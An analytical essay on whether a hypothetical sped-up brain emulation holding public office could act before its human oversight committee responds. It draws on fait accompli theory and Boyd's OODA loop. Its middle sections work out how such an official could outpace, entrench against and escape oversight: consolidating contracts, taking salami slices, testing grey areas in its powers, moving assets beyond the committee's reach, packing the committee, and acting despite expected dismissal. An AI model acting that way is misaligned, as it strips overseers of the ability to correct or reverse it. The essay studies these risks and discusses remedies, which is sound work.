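# Fait accompli strategy and decision speed: could a sped-up emulated official act before human overseers can respond?

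## The emulated official and the slow overseers

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as the original would. Nobody has built one of a human or any other animal. If someone did, a fast enough computer could run it through months of thought in a day. Some writers on AI have proposed emulating trusted people and running them at high speed while society works out how to handle powerful AI systems. If one of these emulations held public office, it might start and finish something before the people entitled to stop it had met.

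An act of this kind is usually called a fait accompli, a unilateral change to the status quo that others must either accept or take on the burden of reversing. For example, if a developer demolishes a historic building the weekend before the planning hearing, the hearing can still go ahead, but too late to save the building.

### What an emulation is, and why it could run fast

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something plausible,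 whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for an emulated official because people in office constantly meet situations that their past writings don't cover.

Building an emulation takes recordings of activity in living neurons, a map of their connections (a connectome), and a mathematical model that combines the two. The mapping destroys the brain, since technicians have to preserve it chemically, cut it up and image the pieces. Even what Zanichelli and colleagues call a "minimal brain emulation" needs a complete and verified connectome, many cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, and interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

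An emulation could run faster than a brain because its speed would depend on computer hardware instead of brain chemistry. The computer advances the model in small steps, each representing perhaps a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. If the hardware computes each step in a tenth of a millisecond, the emulation runs at human speed, but if it needs only a hundredth of a millisecond, the emulation experiences ten seconds for every second of real time. The ratio of subjective time to calendar time is the speed-up factor, k.

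### The state of the field in 2026

Existing models of the human brain run far below k = 1. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), a plain-language companion to the report he led, that the model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. The team had to guess at the wiring by extrapolating from an MRI scan, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has.

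Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published one for the brain and nerve cord of the male fruit fly, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues cite only a map of one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which proofreaders have fully checked 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000. Recording neural activity lags further behind. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with about 300 of them.

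Headlines in 2026 suggested faster progress than the underlying work supported. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced for the company Eon Systems that a fly connectome and a very simple neuron model, connected to a virtual body, had reached "91% behavior accuracy". The company's fuller account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is much more modest. The model largely lacks learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger. Engineers chose by hand how the firing of a few output neurons should move the body, and what the fly sees has little effect on what it does. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed a later wave of online fly demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their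 exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. The creator of the demonstration in his title, a fly playing a video game, admitted that it had been overtrained on one track and could not play others.

In November 2026, Stanford University announced an initiative to build a "digital twin" of the brain. Its scientists plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Imaging from outside the skull cannot pick out individual neurons, so a model built on it, however useful, would count as a simulation rather than an emulation.

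Schons guesses that a first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He calls this optimistic and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. This is a problem for the idea of an emulated official, because people would trust such an official based on a known person's record, which a composite brain would lack.

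### Why anyone would give an emulation authority

The appeal of emulations lies mostly in their motives. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a careers organisation's profile of the subject, notes that an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copies, while the goals of other advanced AI systems are uncertain. People also have long experience of understanding human minds, and an emulation, unlike its original, can run fast and in many copies. The profile also warns that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that their motives might not survive a strange digital environment. Society might also go through two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to still more capable AI.

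People who would welcome a finished emulation disagree about whether to work towards one. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would greatly help humanity, but argues that a project is much more likely to solve only part of the problem, which would mostly speed up AI.

The most common proposal is to copy trusted individuals and run them at digital speed through the critical period of AI development. These emulations could serve as advisers without holding any office. But if a biological human must approve every recommendation, even an adviser at k = 90 gets results only as fast as the human approves them. Anyone who wants the benefit of the speed therefore has a reason to let the emulation act without that approval, which removes the pause in which somebody else might have objected.

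### The case that emulations will not matter

The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that human emulation will arrive too late for this scenario to matter. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, well before any human emulation. Superintelligent AI could then speed up the remaining research, but laboratory neurons would still need one to three months to mature before anyone could measure how their connections change. A mouse emulation would then have to pass behavioural checks before it made sense to slice and scan a human brain. The essay estimates that the whole sequence would take about six months if everything worked first time, and more realistically over a year. By then, it argues, purpose-built AI would do almost any cognitive task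 better and more cheaply than an emulation.

The essay also sets a low ceiling on speed. One emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips just to hold the state of its synapses in memory. With the neurons divided among that many chips, each chip needs about 11 microseconds to compute one 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation. At k = 5 the hardware has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication between chips. At k = 10 it has 10 microseconds, which is too short for the computation alone. At k = 90 it would have about 1.1 microseconds, roughly the time a signal takes to cross the network and return.

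Fidelity is also a concern, because common drugs and small genetic differences alter personality. A slightly wrong model of how synapses change could therefore produce a person who is, in the essay's words, "effectively drunk or insane". The online discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* raises a related worry that a scan may have to capture the densities of dozens of membrane proteins as well as the wiring. A trusted human mind in a position of oversight has political appeal, but according to the essay, biological humans with AI tools could provide most of the same benefit.

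The timing argument looks solid, since it needs only that emulation arrive later than AI, and Schons's dates support that order. The speed ceiling is less secure because it assumes detailed neurons on clusters of present-day chips, and a simpler model might exceed it. The essay cites an estimate that the brain's cognitive work takes about 10^15 operations per second, roughly a thousand times fewer than a detailed emulation would use. It leaves open how far an emulation could be simplified toward that figure without losing the person.

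The essay does describe one world in which emulations might matter, where governments halt AI development for long enough to build them. It roughly guesses a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would permit such a halt, which gives 1% for both. Even though these guesses are rough, an official at k = 90 is clearly a conditional case, and it depends on hardware or compression that nobody has.

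### Converting speed into time

Subjective time equals k times calendar time, so even at k = 5, the essay's ceiling, the emulation would experience five weeks for every week that passes for its overseers.

| Speed-up factor (k) | One calendar day | Six hours | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 days | 30 hours | 5 weeks |
| 30 | about a month | 7.5 days | 210 days |
| 90 | about three months | 22.5 days | 630 days |
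| 365 | a year | about three months | 7 years |
| 1,000 | about 2.7 years | 250 days | about 19 years |

If an emulation at k = 90 still sleeps and rests as its original did, and works eight of every 24 subjective hours, it does 180 hours of work in six calendar hours. In a calendar week it does about 5,000, or roughly two and a half years of work in an ordinary full-time job. The speedup applies only to the emulation's own thinking. Its staff, its bank and the building trade still work at calendar speed, so when a colleague takes ten seconds to answer a question on the telephone, the emulation waits fifteen subjective minutes. How much a fast mind could do despite such waits, and at what price, is a separate calculation.

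### The agency and its committee

In this hypothetical case, an emulated official running at k = 90 heads a public agency that awards grants, signs contracts, issues licences and hires staff. The official answers to a committee of biological humans, which meets every Monday and can suspend the official or cancel decisions. In an emergency, it can convene in six hours.

The committee's decision cycle is the time and the steps it needs to notice a change, understand it, decide and act. Someone has to notice that a contract looks odd. The members have to find time to meet, read the papers and vote, and then a person or a bank has to carry out the decision. Oversight latency, T, is the calendar time from the official's act to the overseers' first effective response, meaning one that stops or reverses something. Six hours is only the time to convene, so it is close to the best case. An act that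 nobody notices on Monday afternoon may well wait until the following Monday. The official experiences the six hours as 22.5 days and the week as 630 days.

A fait accompli can succeed through preclusion, when the overseers could not respond before the outcome was fixed, or through acquiescence, when they could still reverse the outcome but judge that they would lose too much by doing so. Speed most directly affects preclusion. Acquiescence depends on those potential losses and on resolve, which strategic models treat more formally, and a committee may acquiesce to a slow official as readily as to a fast one.

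Fast action before a slow committee does not by itself show that speed made the difference. Suppose that after the official's first visible act there remains an amount W of its own thinking and drafting, measured in subjective time, and an amount E of outside processing, measured in calendar time. If the steps come one after another, the outcome is fixed after E + W/k. Speed is the reason the committee comes too late only when

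E + W/k < T ≤ E + W.

The left-hand side means that the fast official finishes before the committee responds. The right-hand side means that an official with the same powers and plan would not have finished in time at ordinary human speed.

If T is six hours, an emulated official running at k = 90 can complete a set of interlocking contracts that needs ten subjective days of drafting and two hours of outside processing in four hours and forty minutes, before the committee meets. An ordinary official would still be on the first day's drafting at that meeting, so the emulated official finishes in time because of its speed. A single signature that releases an irrevocable payment within a minute also takes effect before the committee meets, but it would do so even at k = 1, and the remedy is to change who may sign. A new headquarters takes a year or more to build at any k, and the committee will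 meet about fifty times before it opens.

Secrecy complicates the test because W counts only the work left after the first visible act. Even a human official can shrink W almost to nothing by preparing everything in secret and then signing it all in one afternoon. A speedup shortens the time the secret must be kept. At k = 90, preparation that an ordinary official would need to conceal for 630 days takes seven days, the time between two Monday meetings.

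For any act within the official's powers, we therefore need to establish whether the outcome could become fixed before the committee can respond, and whether the same attempt would have failed at ordinary human speed.

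## Why a completed act can succeed: strategic models

Even a committee that meets in time may decide to let the official's act stand. Political scientists have studied this kind of decision mostly in territorial disputes, where one state seizes land and its rival has to decide whether to fight for it. They have worked out when it makes sense to give in, and much of their reasoning also applies to a committee deciding whether to cancel a contract.

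### Snatching the wallet

The political scientist Dan Altman uses a wallet to illustrate three ways of taking something from an unwilling owner. A thief who uses brute force knocks the owner down and takes it. One who uses coercion threatens violence unless the owner hands it over. A thief who snatches the wallet and runs has carried out a fait accompli, and the owner must decide whether getting it back is worth a chase and perhaps a fight. The economist Thomas Schelling, an influential Cold War strategist, worked mainly with the distinction between brute force and coercion. A fait accompli differs from coercion because the owner doesn't have to agree to anything, and from brute force because the owner can still fight back, though the thief is betting that he won't.

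In slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman notes that the aim of a fait accompli is to avoid a war, so it works only for limited gains. He also warns that a threat strong enough to deter an all-out attack may fail to deter a fait accompli. Similarly, a committee that would certainly dismiss an official for emptying the agency's accounts might hesitate to dismiss one over a single suspicious contract.

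The act also changes who has to start the fight. While the owner holds the land, an attacker has to cross the border and risk a war, but once the attacker has taken it, the owner has to run that risk to get it back. Richard Maass, in *Salami Tactics* (2021), quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1977 book on international crises: "The former defender is now the potential challenger." In the agency, a committee that could have refused a proposed contract without consequence must now vote to cancel a signed one and deal with an angry supplier.

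A fait accompli doesn't require force, or even a threat. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, gives the example of Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. Of the standard examples, this is the closest to what an official does, because Nasser used the powers of his office to change who controlled an asset. Such an act can also backfire badly. Jackson thinks Nasser probably didn't intend to trigger the Israeli invasion that followed.

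### Why not ask first?

The taker usually loses something even when a fait accompli succeeds, so both sides could in principle do better with a deal. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey, 2020) explains why. Suppose a state can seize land worth 6 but would lose 2 in doing so, for a net gain of 4. If the holder instead gives up land worth 4, the other state does just as well, and the holder keeps land worth 2 that it would otherwise have lost.

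Ahmer Tarar's 2016 paper *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* uses a game-theoretic model to give two reasons why states seize land. In the model, two states dispute something they could divide, and the dissatisfied state can either open negotiations or take a share.

A state may seize land rather than bargain for it because the holder doesn't know how much a seizure would cost the other side. If the holder believes the cost is 4 when it is really 2, it will offer land worth only 2, and the other state will do better by seizing. Telling the holder the true figure may not help, since a state with high costs would also claim low ones.

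The other reason is that negotiating warns the holder, who can use the time to send troops and build defences. If those preparations would raise the cost of a seizure from 2 to 7, the land would no longer be worth taking and the holder would have no reason to offer anything. The holder could promise not to prepare while talks continue, but as Jackson explains, the dissatisfied state has no reason to believe the promise. The state therefore seizes the land while surprise still gives it an advantage.

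For an official, opening negotiations means asking permission, and a request on Monday's agenda gives the committee a chance to refuse or to withdraw the official's power to sign. Speed affects this in two opposite ways. A committee used to human colleagues may badly underestimate what the official can prepare in an afternoon, which makes Tarar's information problem worse. But an official at k = 90 has less need of surprise. It could ask at nine o'clock, see the committee call an emergency meeting, and still finish before the members sat down. Warning protects the committee only if someone can act on it quickly, for instance by freezing the official's signature within minutes.

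Tarar assumes a fixed balance of power. Hastey lets it shift over time and finds that a rising state may start seizing things long before it catches up with its rival, provided it loses little enough by doing so. The declining state can make concessions to prevent this, but it also has more reason to attack early, while it is still strong. If engineers planned to move the official from k = 5 to k = 90 next month, the committee would have a similar reason to restrict the official's powers now.

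### Taking a slice at a time

Salami tactics are a series of faits accomplis, each too small to provoke a strong response. The phrase goes back to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who said in the late 1940s that he had got his domestic rivals to abandon ever larger parts of their party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, describing an intrusion that begins "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then gradually grows.

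Maass models the tactic in two stages. A state first decides whether to take some influence from its rival, perhaps with more to follow. The rival then either accepts the loss or retaliates, which may or may not reverse it. Taking influence and retaliating both use resources. The rival is unsure how much more the state intends to take, so the two sides may weigh the future differently. Retaliation can include sanctions or other punishment short of war, which many earlier models left out.

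From this he derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive:

- Retaliation is expensive for the rival.
- The act is hard to reverse. This gives the state a reason to entrench its gains before the rival has made up its mind.
- The act is cheap to carry out, for example because sympathetic local people do most of the work.
- The rival doesn't much fear further losses. The state can encourage this by claiming a legal right, or by blaming the act on someone who exceeded their orders.
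- The state expects its first success to open the way to others.

An official could arrange much of this through office work. It could sign contracts with heavy cancellation fees, encourage grant recipients to spend the money at once, find a clause in its mandate that seems to permit the act, and describe it as a pilot scheme.

### When overseers should accept

The rival's side of Maass's model reduces to a simple rule, which we can restate for a committee. Let V be the value of what the committee would recover by reversing the act, F the future losses that a successful reversal would prevent, p the chance that reversal works, and C its cost. If the committee accepts the act, it loses V + F. If it tries to reverse the act, it pays C for certain, and with probability 1 − p it fails and loses V + F as well. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

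V + F < C + (1 − p)(V + F),

which simplifies to

C > p(V + F).

This simplified model treats the committee as one person who knows all four quantities. It also assumes that a failed attempt deters nothing, though an official who has just survived a difficult inquiry might well be more careful afterwards.

Suppose the official has given a long contract to a favoured supplier, with V = 10, F = 5 and C = 8. Just after the signing, p is 0.8. The expected benefit of reversal is 0.8 × 15 = 12, which is more than C, so the committee should cancel. The official then consolidates by releasing the previous supplier, moving the agency's records to the new one and signing further agreements that depend on the first. If this cuts p to 0.3, the expected benefit falls to 4.5 and the committee should let the contract stand. The break-even point is p = 8/15, or about 0.53.

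| Term | Meaning | Effect of the official's speed |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that reversal works | Falls sooner in calendar time, because the official can consolidate before the committee meets |
| C | Cost of reversal | Can rise, as the official adds penalties, dependent agreements and documents for the committee to read |
| V | Value recovered | Unchanged for a given act, since it depends on what the official took |
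| F | Future losses prevented | Not lowered by speed, and may rise if the committee realises how much the official could do before the next meeting |

Suppose that consolidation takes as much work as the interlocking contracts in the earlier example, which took four hours and forty minutes at k = 90, and that p falls linearly from 0.8 to 0.3 as consolidation proceeds. At k = 90, p falls below the break-even point after about two and a half hours, so a committee that needs six hours to convene will find the contract no longer worth reversing. At k = 1, the same work takes just over ten days, and the committee has more than five days to act. At k = 5, the ceiling in the sceptical essay on emulation, the committee has nearly 27 hours, so an emergency meeting would still be in time if someone noticed the contract that day.

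The rule also explains why small slices can work. The largest loss the committee will accept is C/p − F, which is 5 when p = 0.8. It would therefore reverse a single loss of 10 but accept three separate losses of 4, which add up to 12. This works only if cancelling a small contract costs the committee about as much as cancelling a large one. That is plausible if most of the cost comes from calling a meeting, taking legal advice and disrupting the agency, but less so if it comes from compensating the supplier.

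The committee can defeat the tactic in two ways. If the first slice makes it more suspicious and raises F from 5 to 7, the largest loss it will accept falls to 3, and it will reverse the next slice of 4. It can also consider the contracts together. If one vote can cancel all three for a total cost of 8, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 17 = 13.6, and the committee should cancel them. Speed may even hurt the official, because salami tactics rely on rivals getting used to each loss before the next one comes. If the official takes all its slices between two Monday meetings, the committee will see them all at once. To hide the combined loss, the official would have to slow down to roughly the committee's pace.

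### Too late, or unwilling

Preclusion and acquiescence can look alike from outside because the result stands in both cases. Under the rule, preclusion means that p has reached zero before the committee can first act, while acquiescence means that p is still above zero but C exceeds p(V + F).

Kofman (2020) draws on this distinction in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy* to object to how American defence planners use the term "fait accompli". He writes that they apply it to scenarios in which Russia overruns the Baltic states, or China takes Taiwan, before US forces can intervene. Kofman regards these as plans for winning a war quickly, which is a different strategy. He defines a fait accompli as "winning without fighting because you expect the other side not to show up". In his account, it usually involves something small, such as an uninhabited island or a mountain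 pass, and the taker's judgement of the owner's will matters far more than the military balance.

By that standard, an official that finishes before the committee can convene looks more like a rapid conqueror. Its success depends on timing, however determined the committee is. Land grabs that succeeded because the owner didn't think the land was worth a war are therefore evidence about acquiescence, and provide little evidence about whether speed can prevent a response.

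Maass gives speed more weight. He advises defenders to deny quick victories and to lengthen the time an invader needs to consolidate control. Both views fit the acceptance rule because they apply to stakes of different sizes. If C is greater than V + F, the committee should accept the act even when reversal is certain to work. With C = 8 and F = 5, this holds whenever V is less than 3, and an official working at ordinary human speed would succeed too. When V is greater than 3, the official has to lower p before the committee acts, so speed can decide the outcome.

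The two problems also call for different remedies. In his slides for NSI, Altman recommends deterrence and reversal over defence. He says tripwires are often the best tool because a small force in the way makes a response more likely. Maass prefers forces that can hold the ground themselves, because a tripwire still depends on someone choosing to fight afterwards. A tripwire that only commits the committee to meet may help if its members would otherwise have let the act stand, but it does nothing if they will meet too late to respond.

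### What makes an act hard to undo

Some acts are physically irreversible. Once the official has published confidential records, the committee can punish the official or compensate the people affected, but nobody can make the records secret again.

Other acts can still be reversed at a price. The committee could cancel a computer contract, pay the penalty and rehire the staff who ran the old system, but it might decide not to. Here the official succeeds by raising C. The committee's position can improve later, for instance when the contract comes up for renewal or a cheaper replacement appears.

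An official might also change who has the authority to reverse its decisions. It could transfer the agency's assets to a foundation outside the committee's control, or use a power of appointment to fill the committee with allies. Undoing the act might then be easy and inexpensive, but nobody with the power to undo it would want to. In terms of the rule, V and F now depend on the judgment of whoever holds that authority. Such changes consist largely of drafting and registration, so they suit a fast mind, but the official must already have the necessary powers.

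Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how advanced AI could make institutions last for very long periods, describes a related arrangement in which an institution's values might be changeable only by certain people's decisions. It also suggests that an institution could store an emulation and start a fresh copy whenever it wanted a judgement unaffected by later experience. Human officials eventually retire or die, which gives someone else a chance to revisit their decisions, but an emulated official that had written itself into the rules need not do either.

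Forethought's boldest claims, about institutions that last for millions of years, assume the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. The head of one agency has far less backing, and a court or legislature above the committee could usually restore the committee's authority. An official who changes the committee's rules would therefore mostly delay being overruled, unless it could also change the rules of those higher bodies.

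### From states to officials

A state that loses land usually has no higher authority that can force its rival to return it. A committee, however, may be able to declare the contract void, order the bank to stop payment and dismiss the official, with courts and police to enforce its decisions. It also doesn't have to fear war, which accounts for much of the cost of retaliation between states. If legal authority cuts C from 8 to 1 in the earlier example, the committee should reverse the contract even after consolidation has reduced p to 0.3, because the expected benefit of 4.5 still exceeds the cost.

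Legal authority to reverse an official's decisions doesn't remove every obstacle to doing so. A state that seizes land generally keeps and defends it, whereas an official's decisions benefit suppliers, grant recipients and newly hired staff. Many of them will have acted in good faith, and they may go to court to protect their position long after the official has gone. The committee may also depend on the service it would have to interrupt.

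The limits of the emulated official's authority may also be unclear. Altman's 2015 dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that red lines with grey areas are especially vulnerable to faits accomplis. The limits on an official's powers have many such grey areas. For example, a rule that contracts over £1 million need approval leaves open whether two linked contracts of £900,000 count as one. A fast official could read every such rule closely and test several of them in a morning.

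Maass also assumes that each side counts the other's gain as its own loss, whereas a committee and its official normally share at least some aims. The committee may find that it would have approved the contract anyway. In that case it has lost little besides its say in the matter, so V is close to zero. This makes acceptance harder to interpret, since the members may let the act stand simply because they agree with it.

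The power of dismissal looks like the biggest advantage that overseers have over rival states, but it doesn't always deter. In a second scenario, Maass considers a state that expects retaliation and goes ahead regardless. In the notation used here, it does so when

(1 − p)G > c + u,

where G is the taker's gain if the act survives, c the cost of carrying it out and u the punishment. Suppose that G = 10 and c = 1, and that the official counts dismissal as a loss of 5. When p is 0.8, the expected gain is only 2 against costs of 6, and the official holds back. If it can consolidate quickly enough to bring p down to 0.3 before the committee acts, the expected gain is 7, and it goes ahead knowing that it will lose its post. An official who cares more about the outcome than about staying in office will have a smaller u, and will need even less encouragement. Dismissal would at least stop it taking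 another slice, provided the committee can still enforce the order.

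## Acting inside an opponent's decision cycle: theories of tempo

In the examples so far, speed lets the official finish sooner but doesn't slow the committee, which needs six hours to convene at any k. Some military theorists claim that acting fast also slows the opponent, because people lose track of a situation that keeps changing. If that were true of committees, oversight latency would grow with the official's speed, and even a plan that took longer than six hours might succeed.

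The claim comes mainly from John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who used his retirement to develop a general theory of conflict from the lessons of air combat. He published very little, and his ideas are recorded mostly in slides for a fifteen-hour briefing, which Air University Press collected in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

### From dogfights to a theory of conflict

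By the traditional count, American fighters in the Korean War shot down about ten MiGs for every aircraft they lost. Beakley's *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop* describes two advantages of the American F-86 over the MiG-15. The F-86's bubble canopy let the pilot see an attacker behind him, and the aircraft could roll faster. The pilot would roll into a turn towards the MiG and then reverse, leaving the slower-rolling MiG pointing the wrong way.

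Boyd called an abrupt change of this kind a fast transient, which has little to do with top speed. He wanted a fighter that could both gain and lose energy faster than its opponent, since a pilot who slows sharply can make a pursuer overshoot. He drew the same lesson from tests of two prototype fighters in 1974, and then thought he saw it in Germany's defeat of France in 1940 and in Israel's 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, quotes the slogan Boyd drew from these cases: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

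Boyd said that each side in a conflict observes, orients, decides and acts, a cycle he called the OODA loop. In the agency, the committee observes when an auditor reports a strange contract. It orients by working out what the contract means, decides by voting, and acts when the bank or supplier receives its order.

In Boyd's account, a faster rhythm confuses the slower side because that side's picture of events keeps going out of date. By the time it works out what is happening and responds, the situation has changed and it has to start again. After a few rounds, the faster side's behaviour no longer fits any pattern the slower side can recognise. Boyd's stated aim was to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time".

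That phrase describes two effects. Under the earlier test for speed, the fast official beats the committee when E + W/k < T. The official can make W/k smaller by compressing its own time or make T larger by stretching the committee's time, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, examines Boyd's list of the states he wanted to produce in an enemy, which starts with uncertainty and doubt and ends with panic and chaos. Price argues that Boyd chose the order deliberately, and that each state makes recovery harder and can lead into the next. On this reading, Boyd's method can work without causing panic, because even a little doubt makes people slower to interpret what they see.

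### Why orientation comes first

Boyd thought orientation was "the most important part of the OODA loop". By orientation he meant the picture of the world that people bring to events, formed by their inheritance, culture, past experience and present circumstances. It affects what they notice, which options occur to them and how they carry them out. Two committees with different orientations could read the same contract, and one could see a sensible saving while the other saw the start of a takeover.

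When John Boyd finally drew the OODA loop, in 1995, he added arrows that run straight from orientation to action, bypassing decision. Well-prepared people often act this way. A post on the blog Slightly East of New (2015) gives the example of American Corsair pilots in the Second World War, who knew that a Japanese Zero couldn't turn right effectively in a fast dive. With a Zero behind them, they dived, turned right and came round behind it. They could react almost instantly because they had done the thinking beforehand, but such reactions involve very little fresh analysis.

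An emulated official wouldn't face quite the same trade-off. At k = 90, a full subjective day lasts sixteen minutes, so the official could weigh a contract at length and still answer before a human colleague had finished the first page. But it couldn't gather ninety times as much experience of the outside world in those sixteen minutes, so it would be thinking for longer with much the same information.

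### Do real organisations run in loops?

The British officer Jim Storr objected that armies don't observe, orient, decide and act strictly in turn. *Boyd's OODA Loop* (Richards, 2020) quotes his arithmetic. A division, a formation of many thousands of soldiers, apparently takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, so a strictly sequential loop would last at least 36 hours. If something happened just after the division had finished observing, it could go unnoticed for up to 36 hours and planning would take another 12, so the response might not begin for two days. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr concluded that "there is no OODA loop" and that armies observe, orient and act all the time, making decisions now and then.

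Richards, who worked with Boyd on the 1995 drawing, replies that Boyd never drew the simple circle that Storr attacks, and never claimed that going round it faster gave a decisive advantage. Many soldiers nonetheless learned the circle. A note in the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, reproduced in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, credits Boyd with the view that the faster side's advantage grows with every cycle. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) cites a Pentagon planning document that promised "OODA-loop dominance". Boyd somewhat encouraged this reading when he wrote in an early slide that to win "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries".

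Storr's objection applies less to the committee than to an army. A body that meets on Mondays, reads papers circulated in advance and can act only by a vote comes close to the sequential loop that he thought no real headquarters used. But his point also suggests how overseers could respond faster. If auditors watch the accounts continuously and can alert the members at any hour, the delay depends on how quickly one alarm gets through rather than on how long the committee's full cycle of business takes.

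Storr also doubted that the loop described fighter pilots. In *The Human Face of War* he wrote that the biographies of leading aces show "almost no trace of iterative behaviour in combat". The aces sized up a situation intuitively and struck. Beakley, who flew in combat himself, answers that all four steps still take place, but that long training lets pilots complete them in an instant. He also describes a slower case, in which a ground-attack pilot under fire from a MiG has to work out where he is, which way the sea lies and when to break off.

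He also mentions that in most of the air combat over Vietnam, the pilot who was shot down never saw the attacker. Those pilots had no chance to become confused, so their defeats fit the simpler half of Boyd's formula, finishing first, but don't support the other half, confusing the opponent.

Other critics attack how Boyd reached his conclusions. Brown and Osinga list complaints that he argued by analogy from dogfights to whole wars, borrowed theorems from physics and mathematics that don't apply to societies, and looked for confirming cases without testing the idea. Stephen Robinson's 2021 book *The Blind Strategist* found Boyd's historical research flawed, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote the introduction to his and Brown's volume, thinks most critics have engaged only with the slogan, but even he finds remarkable shortfalls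 in Boyd's handling of history.

Richards writes that anyone who produces confusion and paralysis in an opponent is operating inside the opponent's loop, however one draws it. If this defence holds, the claim that operating inside the loop causes confusion is true by definition, and no battle could be evidence against it. To learn whether speed causes confusion, we would have to measure the two separately, which Boyd doesn't do in his slides.

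### Fast in the wrong direction

Boyd's colleague Chuck Spinney tried to distinguish speed from what he called quickness. *Speed versus Quickness* (Spinney, 2025) describes a slow army that spends months persuading a faster one to expect an attack in the wrong place, and has a way to check that the deception is working. When the real attack comes, the faster army rushes its troops in the wrong direction, so its speed makes its position worse. Spinney says Boyd would have called the slow army the quicker of the two, because it controlled the pace of events.

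Spinney's historical parallel is the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944. The Allies invented an army to suggest that they would land near Calais, and they could read German codes well enough to see that the Germans believed it. He credits this advantage with delaying the German armoured reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead.

Kummer (2025), in *A few thoughts on “Speed versus Quickness”*, sees little evidence that the deception meaningfully changed German deployments, and puts more weight on Hitler's strange command arrangements. Accounts differ in the details, but in his version a call about the landings came at roughly six in the morning and Hitler received the news at about noon. This reading of the day is more useful for the agency, because the German commanders who wanted the reserves had to wait about six hours for someone with the authority to answer, even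 if the deception hadn't confused them.

Slower decisions can also be better. Richards cites a study of car development which found that a company can finish a design sooner by delaying decisions until it is sure it won't have to reopen them. Price points out that insurgents often keep the initiative at a slow tempo simply by outlasting their enemy.

Wrong information is particularly dangerous for a fast official. Suppose the official gets its figures for the agency's cash from an overnight bank report, and one night the report contains an error. At k = 90, it will work with that error for three months of its own time before the next report arrives, and it may sign dozens of agreements based on the wrong figures. The committee would then face a set of completed acts that nobody intended as a fait accompli.

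### When the process outruns its controller

Anders Sandberg, who researches emulation and long-term risk, analysed speed without relying on confusion in his 2018 paper *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom*. The paper is about time compression, which means fitting more activity into the same amount of calendar time as computing gets faster. One risk he identifies is a gap between the speed of a process and the speed of whoever is meant to control it.

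The idea is familiar from steering. A driver who sees the road with a two-second delay can manage at walking pace, because the car moves less than three metres during the delay. At 100 kilometres an hour it moves about 56 metres, and even a calm, skilled driver who is fully aware of the delay will leave the road at the first bend.

Sandberg's political example is a province that rebels and entrenches itself before the imperial army can arrive. The emperor may understand the rebellion from the first dispatch, but by the time his troops reach the province, its walls are up and its new government is collecting taxes, so the chance of reversal has fallen, as the previous section described. Distance delays the army, but a committee in the next room could be just as late to stop an emulated official, because the official can act much faster than the committee.

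Institutions already cope with activities that run at very different speeds by arranging themselves in layers. A legislature might revise the agency's founding law once a decade, while the committee sets a budget every year and the official awards grants every day. The slower layers set limits in advance instead of reviewing each act of the faster ones, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall. The arrangement fails when an act in a fast layer uses up something that a slower layer is supposed to control. If the official can commit ten years of the budget in an afternoon, the committee will have nothing left to allocate when it meets the next year.

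Sandberg also identifies an upper limit on useful decision speed, because even if computers get much faster, no decision can sensibly come before the information it depends on. Much of that information arrives at the speed of the outside world. If the official funds a six-month trial at k = 90, it must either wait 45 subjective years for the result or decide without it. Slow outside steps also limit how much time working faster can save, a constraint that computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

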